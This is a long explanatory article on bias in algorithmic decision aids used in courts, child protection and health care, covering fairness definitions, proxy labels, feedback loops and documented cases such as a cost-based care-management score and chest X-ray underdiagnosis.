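# Bias in AI-supported decisions about vulnerable people, and whether it keeps professionals from using the tools

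## What is a decision aid, and what does it mean to call one biased?

A decision aid is software that gives a professional a score, label, summary or recommendation about a person. The professional still makes the decision. Doctors use decision aids to estimate who is ill or may soon become ill, judges use them to estimate who will miss a hearing, and social workers use them to sort reports of abuse and neglect. Many of the people affected by these decisions are poor, sick, disabled, very young, in detention or dependent on a public service, which makes them more vulnerable than others to harm from a wrong decision.

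Much of the unease about decision aids concerns bias, the possibility that an aid treats some patients, defendants or families worse than others for no good reason. Many professionals cite bias as a reason for caution, but the worry does not necessarily keep them from using the tools. In some professions, use and worry have increased together.

### Scores, diagnoses and summaries

The simplest aids are risk scores, numbers that express how likely a future event is. American courts use one called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when a judge decides whether to release an arrested person before trial. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the organisation that helps courts use the tool, the assessment draws on nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier failures to come to court. It does not use race, income or address. Each factor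 carries a fixed number of points, and the totals convert into two scales from 1 to 6, one for missing a hearing and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for the likelihood of arrest for a violent offence.

The PSA does not itself recommend release or detention. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, each local court system writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, and the judge, who may also hear the prosecution and the defence, makes the final decision. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have introduced the PSA statewide.

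Child-protection offices face a similar problem when a teacher or neighbour phones to report suspected abuse and a call screener has to decide whether to open an investigation. Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a risk score to help them since August 2016, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The score runs from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the software makes investigation the default, though supervisors can override this, according to *AFST Disparities*, a study of the tool in use. The model predicts whether the child will be removed from the home, an official decision used as a proxy for harm, although the county describes the score as an estimate of harm to the child.

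*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* defines diagnostic models as models that estimate the probability that a patient currently has a particular disease, and notes that some use a handful of variables and others hundreds. Many analyze images. In an eye clinic, for instance, a nurse photographs the retina of a patient with diabetes, software labels whether the photograph shows signs of damage, and a doctor decides whether to refer the patient. A second examination can show whether the label was right. Risk scores, which predict future events, are harder to check, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out, because a score that means a 70 percent chance of reoffending is accurate if seven in ten people who receive it reoffend, even for the three who do not.

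Language models, the newest of these aids, are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write an answer to whatever the user types. A social worker with a 200-page case file might ask one for a summary before a home visit, and a doctor might ask one for possible diagnoses. The answer may contain no number to check, and an unfair difference can come from the choice of an adjective or from a fact that a summary leaves out.

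In all these settings one person decides and another lives with the result, and the same mistake harms some people more than others. If bail is set too high, a defendant with savings is only inconvenienced, while one without savings stays in jail. Poverty also makes a mistake harder to correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher David Gray Grant that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so a reliable person from a poor neighbourhood has trouble showing that she is reliable. Mistakes are also harder to correct when people depend on a single service, since a family cannot take its case to a different child-protection office.

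### Counting the errors

Suppose a court scores 1,000 defendants, half from group A and half from group B, and flags those who seem likely to miss a hearing. Suppose we also know what each defendant would do if released, which is never quite possible in practice. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Would miss a hearing, flagged | Would miss a hearing, not flagged | Would attend, flagged | Would attend, not flagged | Total |
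|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 40 | 40 | 360 | 500 |
| Group B | 180 | 20 | 120 | 180 | 500 |
| Everyone | 240 | 60 | 160 | 540 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. It is 20% in group A, where 100 of 500 people would miss a hearing, and 40% in group B, where 200 of 500 would.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the aid wrongly flags. Group A has 400 people who would attend, and the aid flags 40 of them, or 10%. Group B has 300 people who would attend, and the aid flags 120 of them, or 40%. The denominator is everyone in the group who would attend, not everyone the aid flags.

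The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the aid misses. The aid misses 40 of the 100 people with the outcome in group A (40%) and 20 of the 200 in group B (10%).

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. It is 60 of 100 in group A and 180 of 300 in group B, so 60% in both.

Calibration extends that idea to every value of a score. Suppose the software prints "60%" beside each flagged name and "10%" beside each of the others. The positive predictive value shows that the 60% is right for both groups. The 10% is also right for both, since 40 of the 400 unflagged people in group A and 20 of the 200 in group B would miss a hearing. The aid is therefore calibrated, because a given score means the same probability in either group. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz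 Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, warns that calibration is a fact about everyone with the same score and gives no information about what any one of them will do.

### Three meanings of fairness

A defence lawyer whose clients are in group B would call this invented aid unfair, because her clients who would have come to court are four times as likely to be flagged as similar clients in group A. She wants equal error rates, which the technical literature also calls separation or equalized odds. This standard protects the people about whom the aid is wrong, and it draws attention to who is harmed by the mistakes, which *Classification* treats as the central question.

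Which error matters more depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. If flagged defendants are jailed, the harm comes from false positives, which are more common in group B. If they are only sent a text message reminding them of their court date, a needless flag does almost no harm, and the harm comes from missing people who needed the reminder. On the same figures, group A is then worse off, because 40% of those who needed a reminder are missed, compared with 10% in group B.

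The court's statistician might answer that the aid is fair because a score of 60% means a 60% risk whichever group the defendant belongs to. This standard, called calibration within groups, protects defendants from scores that overstate their group's risk and lets a judge read every score in the same way. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, holds that it is the only one of the statistical measures that fairness requires.

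Calibration is a weak guarantee of fairness, however. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows how a lender could discriminate with a perfectly calibrated score. The lender scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants within each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the score is calibrated for both groups, but the lender still refuses loans to creditworthy minority applicants in risky neighbourhoods.

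They are just as critical of equal error rates. Where the true spread of risk differs between groups, an accurate score will produce different error rates, and making the rates equal can mean treating some low-risk people as high-risk and some high-risk people as low-risk. When base rates differ, a designer cannot satisfy both standards except in highly restrictive cases. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) restates this result, which emerged from the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts.

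The third standard compares individuals. Its best-known mathematical form comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which requires "that similar individuals are treated similarly". Someone first defines a distance that measures how similar people are for the task, and the aid must then give similar people similar results. This protects a person from faring worse than someone whose relevant facts are the same. The standard's weak point is defining the distance. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that policymakers have to do this, that it is not simple, and that people who count as similar for one purpose may not for another. For example, two defendants who each missed one hearing may look similar even though one of them was in hospital that day.

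Hiding race, sex and other protected traits from the software often fails, because many small clues in the remaining data can together reveal the trait. It can also harm people, as Corbett-Davies and Goel show with women defendants, who typically commit fewer later violent crimes than men with similar records. A score that ignores sex overstates these women's risk, so some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use tools specific to each sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat people of similar risk alike. The invented court does this if it detains everyone at 60% risk, which produces the unequal error rates in the table.

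Another way to make the idea precise is counterfactual fairness, which requires that the prediction stay the same if the same person belonged to a different group. In a counterfactual audit, a related practical test, a researcher changes only the patient's or client's group in an otherwise identical case and compares the outputs. Such audits suit language models well because they don't require a record of who turned out to be ill or to reoffend.

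### Disparity, bias and stereotyping

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in scores, errors or decisions, such as the gap between 10% and 40% in the table. An aid is biased if it systematically treats groups differently in a way that the purpose of the decision does not justify. Identifying bias therefore requires a judgment about what the decision is for, as well as the arithmetic that establishes a disparity.

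American employment law makes a similar distinction. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high-school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1971, regardless of its motives, because the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who recount the case, point out that the same disparity would have been lawful if the job had really required the diploma.

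According to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, a clinical model may perform differently across groups because of biological differences or because of biases in society, the data or the algorithm, and either can lead to unequal outcomes for patients. A gap in performance can therefore be harmful even when its cause is biological.

Accuracy is not always a sufficient defence either. Suppose group B misses more hearings because few buses run from its part of town to the courthouse. The score is then accurate, but detaining people because of it adds a second disadvantage to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's argument that compounding an earlier injustice in this way is always a reason against an action, though other reasons can outweigh it.

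Many writers use "bias" more loosely. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, includes any "otherwise disparate performance or outcomes" across groups, and *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* includes differences in performance that may lead to different outcomes between subgroups. Readers comparing studies need to check which definition each one uses, because what a study calls bias may be only a disparity under the strict definition.

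Stereotyping is narrower than either, and means assuming something about a person from their group membership instead of from the facts of the case. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* gives the example of the belief that Black people tolerate more pain, which leads to their pain being systematically undertreated. Bias can also arise without a stereotype. The same review mentions software for pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through the skin, that is less accurate on darker skin even though nobody has assumed anything about the patient. Nor does a stereotype always bias the decision. A language model might describe a homeless patient as a probable drinker, with nothing in the notes to suggest it, and still recommend the right treatment.

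The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because every risk score generalises from other people. A defendant who has missed two hearings gets a score based on what past defendants who missed two hearings went on to do. Some philosophers accept generalisations even about race or sex, provided the decision-maker also considers how a person's own choices set him apart from the group. Others would rule out any judgment based on membership of certain groups.

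### From intending to use an aid to acting on it

"Adoption" can also mean several things. A professional may intend to use an aid, which is what a survey about future plans measures. She may have access to it because her employer bought it, perhaps without consulting her. She may open it and read the output, and the output may influence her decision. Fear of unfairness could affect any of these steps, and a study of one step doesn't show whether fear affects the others.

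A tool's influence on decisions matters most to the people being judged. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* gives two extreme examples: an inaccurate score is no great concern if every judge ignores it, while a perfectly fair one can do harm if judges use it selectively to justify harsher treatment of communities of colour.

Some child-protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado, adopted a risk score in the sense that they had access to it and used it, but it barely influenced their decisions. The score rated from 1 to 20 the risk that a child would leave home for out-of-home care within two years. The county's child-protection office randomly assigned some teams of caseworkers to see it and others to work without it. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read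 transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. Teams with access discussed a case first and then looked up the score, if there was one. They moved on when the score matched their judgment, found it uninformative when it fell in the middle of the scale, and usually explained it away when it did not match. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no statistically significant association between scores and decisions. They also found no resistance to the tool on principle.

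The same kind of score seems to have influenced screeners more in Allegheny County. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that screeners' decisions moved closer to the predicted risk after the tool was introduced. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the office may have contributed. Douglas County, by contrast, assigned access to the tool at random, but its transcripts came from a single small office soon after the tool's introduction.

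## How does bias get into a decision aid?

Bias can enter a decision aid at every step of its development and use, often without anyone being prejudiced. Developers choose an outcome to predict, gather records of past cases, pick the inputs and fit a model. Someone then sets the score at which a person gets help or loses their freedom. Once an office starts using the aid, the resulting decisions become records for the next version. Fixing bias at one step may not fix it at another. For example, adding more records of a neglected group does not help if the records measure the wrong thing.

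### Predicting the wrong thing

Developers can train a model to predict only what someone has recorded. Courts record arrests, which are not the same as offences, and insurers record bills, which are not the same as illness. A recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters is called a proxy label. Random errors in a proxy label do little harm, but errors that differ systematically between groups produce bias.

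Suppose a health service wants to offer extra care to its sickest patients. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with illness scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. People in B have more trouble getting to a doctor, so the service spends 100 per point of illness in A and only 70 in B. A decision aid predicts each person's spending, and the service admits everyone predicted to reach 6,300 or more. That admits people with a score of at least 63 in A, about 370 of them, but only the 100 or so who score at least 90 in B. If the service had ranked people by illness, the same 470 places would have gone to the sickest 235 in each group. Because the aid uses spending as a proxy for illness, 135 people in B lose their places to healthier people in A.

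Even a perfect prediction of spending would have this effect, so checking predictions against actual spending would not detect it. The useful test compares the real outcome, here illness, between groups at the same score. In this example, people with a score of 6,300 have an illness level of 63 in one group and 90 in the other. Obermeyer and colleagues found this kind of gap in a commercial care-management algorithm that predicted medical costs.

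Measuring the real outcome can be expensive, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, point out that a small sample may be enough to check for bias. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used an American health survey that gave every participant a blood test for diabetes. They trained a model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the disease, then compared its scores with a label that also included the blood test results. The scores were too low for every group, and especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably in part because these patients have less access to doctors. Including race as an input did not correct the error.

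### Records of unequal treatment

Hospital records reflect what the staff did as well as how ill the patients were. Developers often label patients who had no test as healthy. If doctors test one group less often, developers mislabel more of its sick members as healthy, and a model trained on those labels underestimates the group's risk.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared emergency department visits by Black and White patients at two teaching hospitals, in Boston and Ann Arbor. They matched the visits by age, sex, complaint and triage score, which is a nurse's rating of urgency. In Boston, 63.0% of the White patients and 61.3% of the Black patients had a blood count, and 10.3% and 9.5% had a blood culture, which helps detect serious infections. The hospital admitted 37.7% of the White patients and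 35.0% of the Black patients. Black patients were, however, more likely to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage. The results in Ann Arbor were similar.

These gaps are small, and nobody knows what the missing tests would have shown, so the study could not measure the effect on a model. Developers can still run the same matched comparison on any records before training on them. To find out which patients needed a test and didn't get one, a hospital would have to test a random sample of patients, whatever the staff would have ordered.

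### Too few examples, or poor measurements

Developers usually fit a model to make its total error as small as possible, and a small group hardly affects the total. If 50 of 1,000 training cases come from one group and the model gets 20% of them wrong, those mistakes add only one percentage point to the overall error rate.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite an audit in which leading speech-recognition programs made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with White speakers, probably because developers had few recordings of Black speakers to train on. *A Scoping Review of Racial Bias Mechanisms and Mitigation Frameworks*, which covers 22 studies of medical software, describes a similar problem in programs that trace the heart on MRI scans. The programs were trained mainly on White patients and were less accurate for minority patients.

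The way to test for bias is to report accuracy separately for each group, with enough people in each to make the figures reliable. For speech transcription, comparing error rates works well because there is no reason to expect one group's words to be harder to transcribe. When a disease is more common in one group, calibration is more informative, as the court example showed.

More data will not help when the measurements are less accurate for some people. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* reports tests of five fingertip devices from an NHS scheme for monitoring COVID patients at home. At the same true oxygen level, the devices read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. This difference can affect care when a clinic uses a cut-off. If the clinic calls in everyone who reads below 92, a light-skinned patient who reads 91.5 gets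 a call, while an equally ill dark-skinned patient who reads 92.5 stays at home. The study found substantial differences in false negative rates.

Language can cause the same kind of error. Ambient scribes are programs that record and transcribe a consultation and draft the doctor's note. A wrong word in the transcript can change a drug's name or dose, according to *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026). The paper also cites an argument by Koenecke and colleagues that such errors disproportionately affect people with speech disorders, psychiatric conditions or non-native accents. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) mentions a study of people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders in which the software disproportionately omitted or substituted words in the patients' speech. An average error rate can hide this if the doctor speaks clearly and does much of the talking. Testers therefore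 need to compare the tool's output with a trustworthy reference, such as a human transcript or an arterial blood sample, separately for each language, skin tone or type of speaker.

### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

Deleting race from the inputs does not change the label or the records. The aid in the spending example did not need anyone's group as an input, because last year's bills would have carried the same information. An input that carries information about a protected trait is called a proxy variable.

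Even routine medical measurements can be proxy variables for race. *A Scoping Review of Racial Bias Mechanisms and Mitigation Frameworks* describes work by Velichkovska and colleagues, who predicted patients' race from vital signs alone with an AUC above 0.70. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random person who has a trait above a random person who lacks it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Developers can test whether any set of inputs predicts race in the same way, but a positive result shows only that the inputs contain information about race, not that this information causes harm.

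Whether an input does harm depends on how it relates to the real outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to reoffend. But heavier policing makes another arrest more likely, so a model that predicts arrests from neighbourhood will give that person the higher score. Some real tools use neighbourhood, including OXREC, a reoffending score that also uses income.

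Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a general rule from this. Developers should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is positively related to the proxy label and negatively related to the real outcome, or the reverse. But the input's relationship to the real outcome is often unknown. In their analysis of 25,918 felony cases from one American county, the researchers had to simulate who reoffended. Adding the place of arrest made the predictions better under some assumptions and worse under others.

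For health care, they could check the rule against actual need, using a synthetic version of the data from the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. One model predicted costs from 150 inputs, including past costs, race, sex and age. The other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. The spending example shows why. A model that used only illness would predict 85 per point for everyone. That prediction would be wrong for both groups, but it would rank people by illness, so the programme would admit about 260 from each.

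When the label is sound, though, leaving out race can cause harm. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from age and body mass index, and assumed that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. Without race, the model puts a slim 30-year-old Asian patient's risk at 1.15%, below the threshold, although about 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. It puts a slim 40-year-old White patient's risk at 1.9%, above it, when the true figure is 1.3%. Overall, the model without race would miss nearly 14% of Asian patients who should expect to benefit from screening, and would screen about 9% of White patients for whom it isn't worthwhile.

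Including race in a model can also help correct for poor records. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied 77,836 adults in the American South. White participants with a recorded family history of colorectal cancer had 74% higher odds of the disease than those without one. A recorded history made no difference among Black participants, whose family histories were probably less complete. A model without race lowers its risk estimate equally for both groups when no family history is recorded. Adding race brought the predictions closer to the actual rates in both groups, and raised the Black share of the higher-risk half of participants from 66.1% to 74.4%.

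Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, found the opposite effect at the same Boston hospital that Chang and colleagues studied. Their label was whether staff had admitted the patient. Adding race to the model lowered the predicted chance of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for White patients, with almost no gain in accuracy. If staff had been admitting too few Black and Hispanic patients, a model that used race would reproduce that pattern more closely.

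A crude adjustment for race or sex can do harm even when the label is unbiased. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a common formula for kidney function delayed Black patients' diagnosis and eligibility for transplants by raising their results about 16%, based on a conjecture about muscle mass. Race or sex should therefore be an input only if it makes predictions of the real outcome more accurate, which developers can learn only by measuring that outcome.

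### What the data pass on and what the model adds

In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) tested whether bias in ClinicalBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, was simply copied from its training data. Its developers had further trained BERT, a general model, on notes from a Boston hospital. Those notes may contain stigmatising language, so Soetan compared the model's output with them.

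Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "White male", hid a word and recorded the probability that the model gave to words such as "refused" or "agreed". He then counted how often each word appeared in the notes of each racial group. The model's probabilities showed 32 statistically significant differences from those for White men. In 21 of these, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients, the difference was in the opposite direction to the one in the notes. For example, "requested" appeared 8.46 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 4.49 times in White patients' notes, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black patients.

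Soetan concludes that the model generates most of the bias itself, and that rebalancing the notes would probably not be enough to remove it. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it seem. If the model's differences were unrelated to those in the notes, about 16 of the 32 would go in the opposite direction by chance. Soetan also counts a difference as amplified only if the model reverses its direction, so a model that exaggerated a real difference in the notes would be counted as merely reflecting it. The word counts are also small. The rates for Hispanic patients all come in steps of about 4.2 per 10,000, which suggests that each step is one occurrence of a word. The detailed results list only 17 of the 32 differences.

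Some of the associations may also come from the general text BERT was first trained on. The audit gives reason to doubt that word counts in the training notes can predict a model's bias, at least for this one model from one hospital. Finding out how a model treats a group requires testing its output.

### A new population and a cut-off

A tool that works well where it was developed can work badly elsewhere, because patients, equipment and record-keeping habits differ. *A Scoping Review of Racial Bias Mechanisms and Mitigation Frameworks* reports that models for analysing breast cancer images were much less accurate for Asian and African patients. People who differ most from the population the tool was developed on are the ones at risk.

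Professionals can check a tool for bias by testing it on local cases before relying on it, looking at calibration as well as ranking. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* notes that most published checks of intensive-care scores report only how well the score separates patients who die from those who survive. A score can do that well and still overstate everyone's risk of death. Comparing total actual deaths with total predicted deaths is not enough either, because an overestimate for one group can cancel out an underestimate for another.

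The choice of cut-off determines how much a flaw in the score matters. In the spending example, a cut-off of 3,500 would admit 650 people from group A and 500 from group B. A cut-off of 6,300 would admit 370 and 100, and any cut-off above 7,000 would admit nobody from group B. The relative gap grows as places become scarcer, even though the score stays the same. Developers can detect this by counting how many people from each group would qualify at several cut-offs, and checking how many of those left out needed the help.

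Using separate cut-offs for each group can create new problems. In the diabetes example, where the scores take race into account, screening both groups at the same rate would require a cut-off of about 1% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Many Asian patients would then miss a useful test, and some White patients would have an unnecessary one.

Budgets can have a similar effect. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a programme of free rides to court in a city where, as in Boston, Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to maximise appearances produced 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. An even split produced 710. Whether the first policy is biased depends on whether the programme is meant only to maximise appearances.

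### Decisions that create the next training data

Once a decision aid is in use, its output affects which facts people record. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who covers two areas. Each day she chooses one at random, with odds that match each area's share of the crimes recorded so far, and she records only what she finds there. If she finds a crime on 10% of visits to the first area and 11% of visits to the second, the second gradually builds up more records, which lead to more visits and more records, until she spends practically all her time there. Crime reports from residents weaken this loop but do not stop it. Choosing between the areas with equal odds every day would reveal the true rates.

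Courts have a related problem, because they learn whether a person reoffends only if they release that person. People can also drop out of the data when they stop using a system. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a speech recogniser that only native speakers still use, so its new training data make it even less suited to anyone else.

In medicine, a feedback loop can be fatal. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model gives him a 9% chance of survival, but the hospital reserves its artificial-lung machines for patients with at least 10%. He dies without one, as do others like him. When developers retrain the model on these deaths, it predicts a 0% chance of survival, even if the machines have improved.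 A loop can also make a useful model look inaccurate. If doctors act on a warning of septic shock and prevent the shock, the warning looks like a false alarm, and the hospital may abandon the model.

Routine accuracy checks can miss the harm a decision aid causes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients with a long predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a short predicted survival, so they don't get the treatment, although they would have benefited most. They die sooner, which widens the survival gap between them and the other patients, and the model then separates the two groups better than before. The same can happen to a group that has always received poor care. An accurate model predicts poor outcomes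 for its members, and doctors who rely on the prediction withhold treatment that could have improved those outcomes.

A more reliable test is to give the aid to some hospitals or teams at random, as Douglas County did with its child-protection teams, and compare what happens to the people served by those with and without it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials but warn that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

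## What has been documented in health care?

The best-known cases of bias in medical decision aids rest on different kinds of evidence. For a kidney formula, researchers counted the years that patients had lost on a transplant waiting list. For chest X-ray software, they counted errors on stored images, and no patient's treatment depended on the result. For a commercial score that hospitals were using to choose patients who need extra care, researchers could see who ranked too low but did not track what happened to them.

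### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, such products score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

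The sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, and White patients with the same score had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Yet the two groups had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995.

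The study's most quoted result comes from a simulation, in which correcting the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. To do this, they used data on how ill each patient turned out to be, which real software has to predict.

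The change was smaller in models that the researchers trained. They built three in the same way, without race as an input, and varied only the label. The table shows how much of all patients' later costs and illness came from the 3% whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
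| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also accounted for less of the later spending, which matters to an insurer that runs the programme mainly to save money.

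The doctors who made the final choice corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random within each score band, at the doctors' actual enrollment rate, would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to include an improved version in a later release.

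The paper reports that plan but does not report that a corrected product is in use, and it does not name the product. For its article *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Scientific American asked eight large insurers and two major hospitals about the results, and all of them declined to comment. Outsiders therefore have few ways to check whether the score a particular hospital uses today still represents cost.

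The study established that the score favoured healthier White patients over sicker Black patients for a programme that was in operation, but it did not measure what happened to the people who missed out. The gaps in blood pressure and blood sugar at equal scores correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. The researchers calculated these figures from other studies that link such measurements to death, so they indicate how much sicker the Black patients were, not how many people died because of the software.

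### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained their own models on three public collections of chest X-rays, including one model on all three together. The collections contain 371,858 images from a Boston hospital, 223,648 from Stanford Hospital, and 112,120 from the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington. Each model marked an image with the diseases it detected or with "no finding". The researchers were worried about triage, where a sick patient whom the software labels healthy may wait longer to see a doctor.

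The paper's main measure, the underdiagnosis rate, is the share of ill patients whom the model labels healthy. This is a false negative rate as that term is used in the court example, but the paper calls it a false positive rate because it treats "no finding" as the positive result.

In the Boston collection, the models missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate of missed disease was often higher still in patients who belonged to two of these groups. It was higher in Hispanic women than in White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

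In the Stanford images, the rates were also highest for women and for younger patients, here those aged 20 to 40. At the NIH hospital, however, men and people over 80 had the highest rates. Small numbers may partly explain this, as the test set contained only 37 images labelled "no finding" from people over 80. The hospital is also unusual because it admits only patients whose illnesses its scientists are studying.

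The evidence on race comes from only some of the images. The Boston collection was the only one that included race and insurance, and it did so only for patients who had been in intensive care, so about 100,000 images lacked this information.

One objection to the study is that a difference in base rates can produce the pattern of errors it found even in a calibrated aid, as it did in the court example. The groups with the most missed disease also had the fewest healthy people wrongly labelled as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as evidence that the models lean towards "healthy" for these groups, since a model that was merely less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds.

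The X-ray models applied the same cut-off to everyone, and patients under 20 had far less disease than older patients. A "no finding" result was more often correct for younger people than for older people, and for women than for men. A doctor could trust that result more for a young woman than for an old man, even though the model missed a larger share of the young women who were ill. The researchers acknowledge the differences in disease rates, but reply that a group whose illnesses go unnoticed more often is at a disadvantage whatever the cause. Differences in disease rates may explain much of the gap between age groups, but it is less clear how much of the racial gap they explain.

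The labels are also uncertain, because software extracted them from radiologists' written reports and nobody had tested whether it worked equally well for every group. The researchers also counted a disease as absent if the report called it uncertain. If radiologists themselves overlook more disease in some groups, a model that repeats their mistake is scored as correct, and the true gap could be larger than the measured one. Errors by the labelling software could make the measured gap either too large or too small. Checking this would require re-examining a sample of patients from each group, ideally with a more accurate scan.

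The simplest correction is to set a separate cut-off for each group so that the model misses the same share of ill people in each. As in the diabetes example, this would lead to unnecessary follow-up for some people. The hospital would also have to know every patient's group, and small groups, such as young Hispanic women on Medicaid, may contain too few patients to set a reliable cut-off.

Such a correction might also fail at another hospital. The models missed disease more often in women in Boston but more often in men at the NIH hospital, so an adjustment in women's favour that closed the gap in Boston could widen it at the NIH hospital. However, the researchers trained a separate model for each place, so this comparison does not directly test what happens when a corrected model is moved to another hospital.

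The problem persists in newer software. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a newer model that learns from images and text together on the Boston collection. The underdiagnosis rates of women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Groups with more errors of one kind again had fewer of the other, so the question about base rates applies here too.

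Both X-ray studies measured a difference in output. Neither followed a patient whose diagnosis came late because of the software.

### Audits of other clinical models

Obermeyer and colleagues could see a commercial product's inputs, its predictions and what later happened to the patients. This access was unusual, because most widely used products are proprietary and closed to independent researchers. Much of the more recent evidence comes instead from models that researchers built and tested on stored records.

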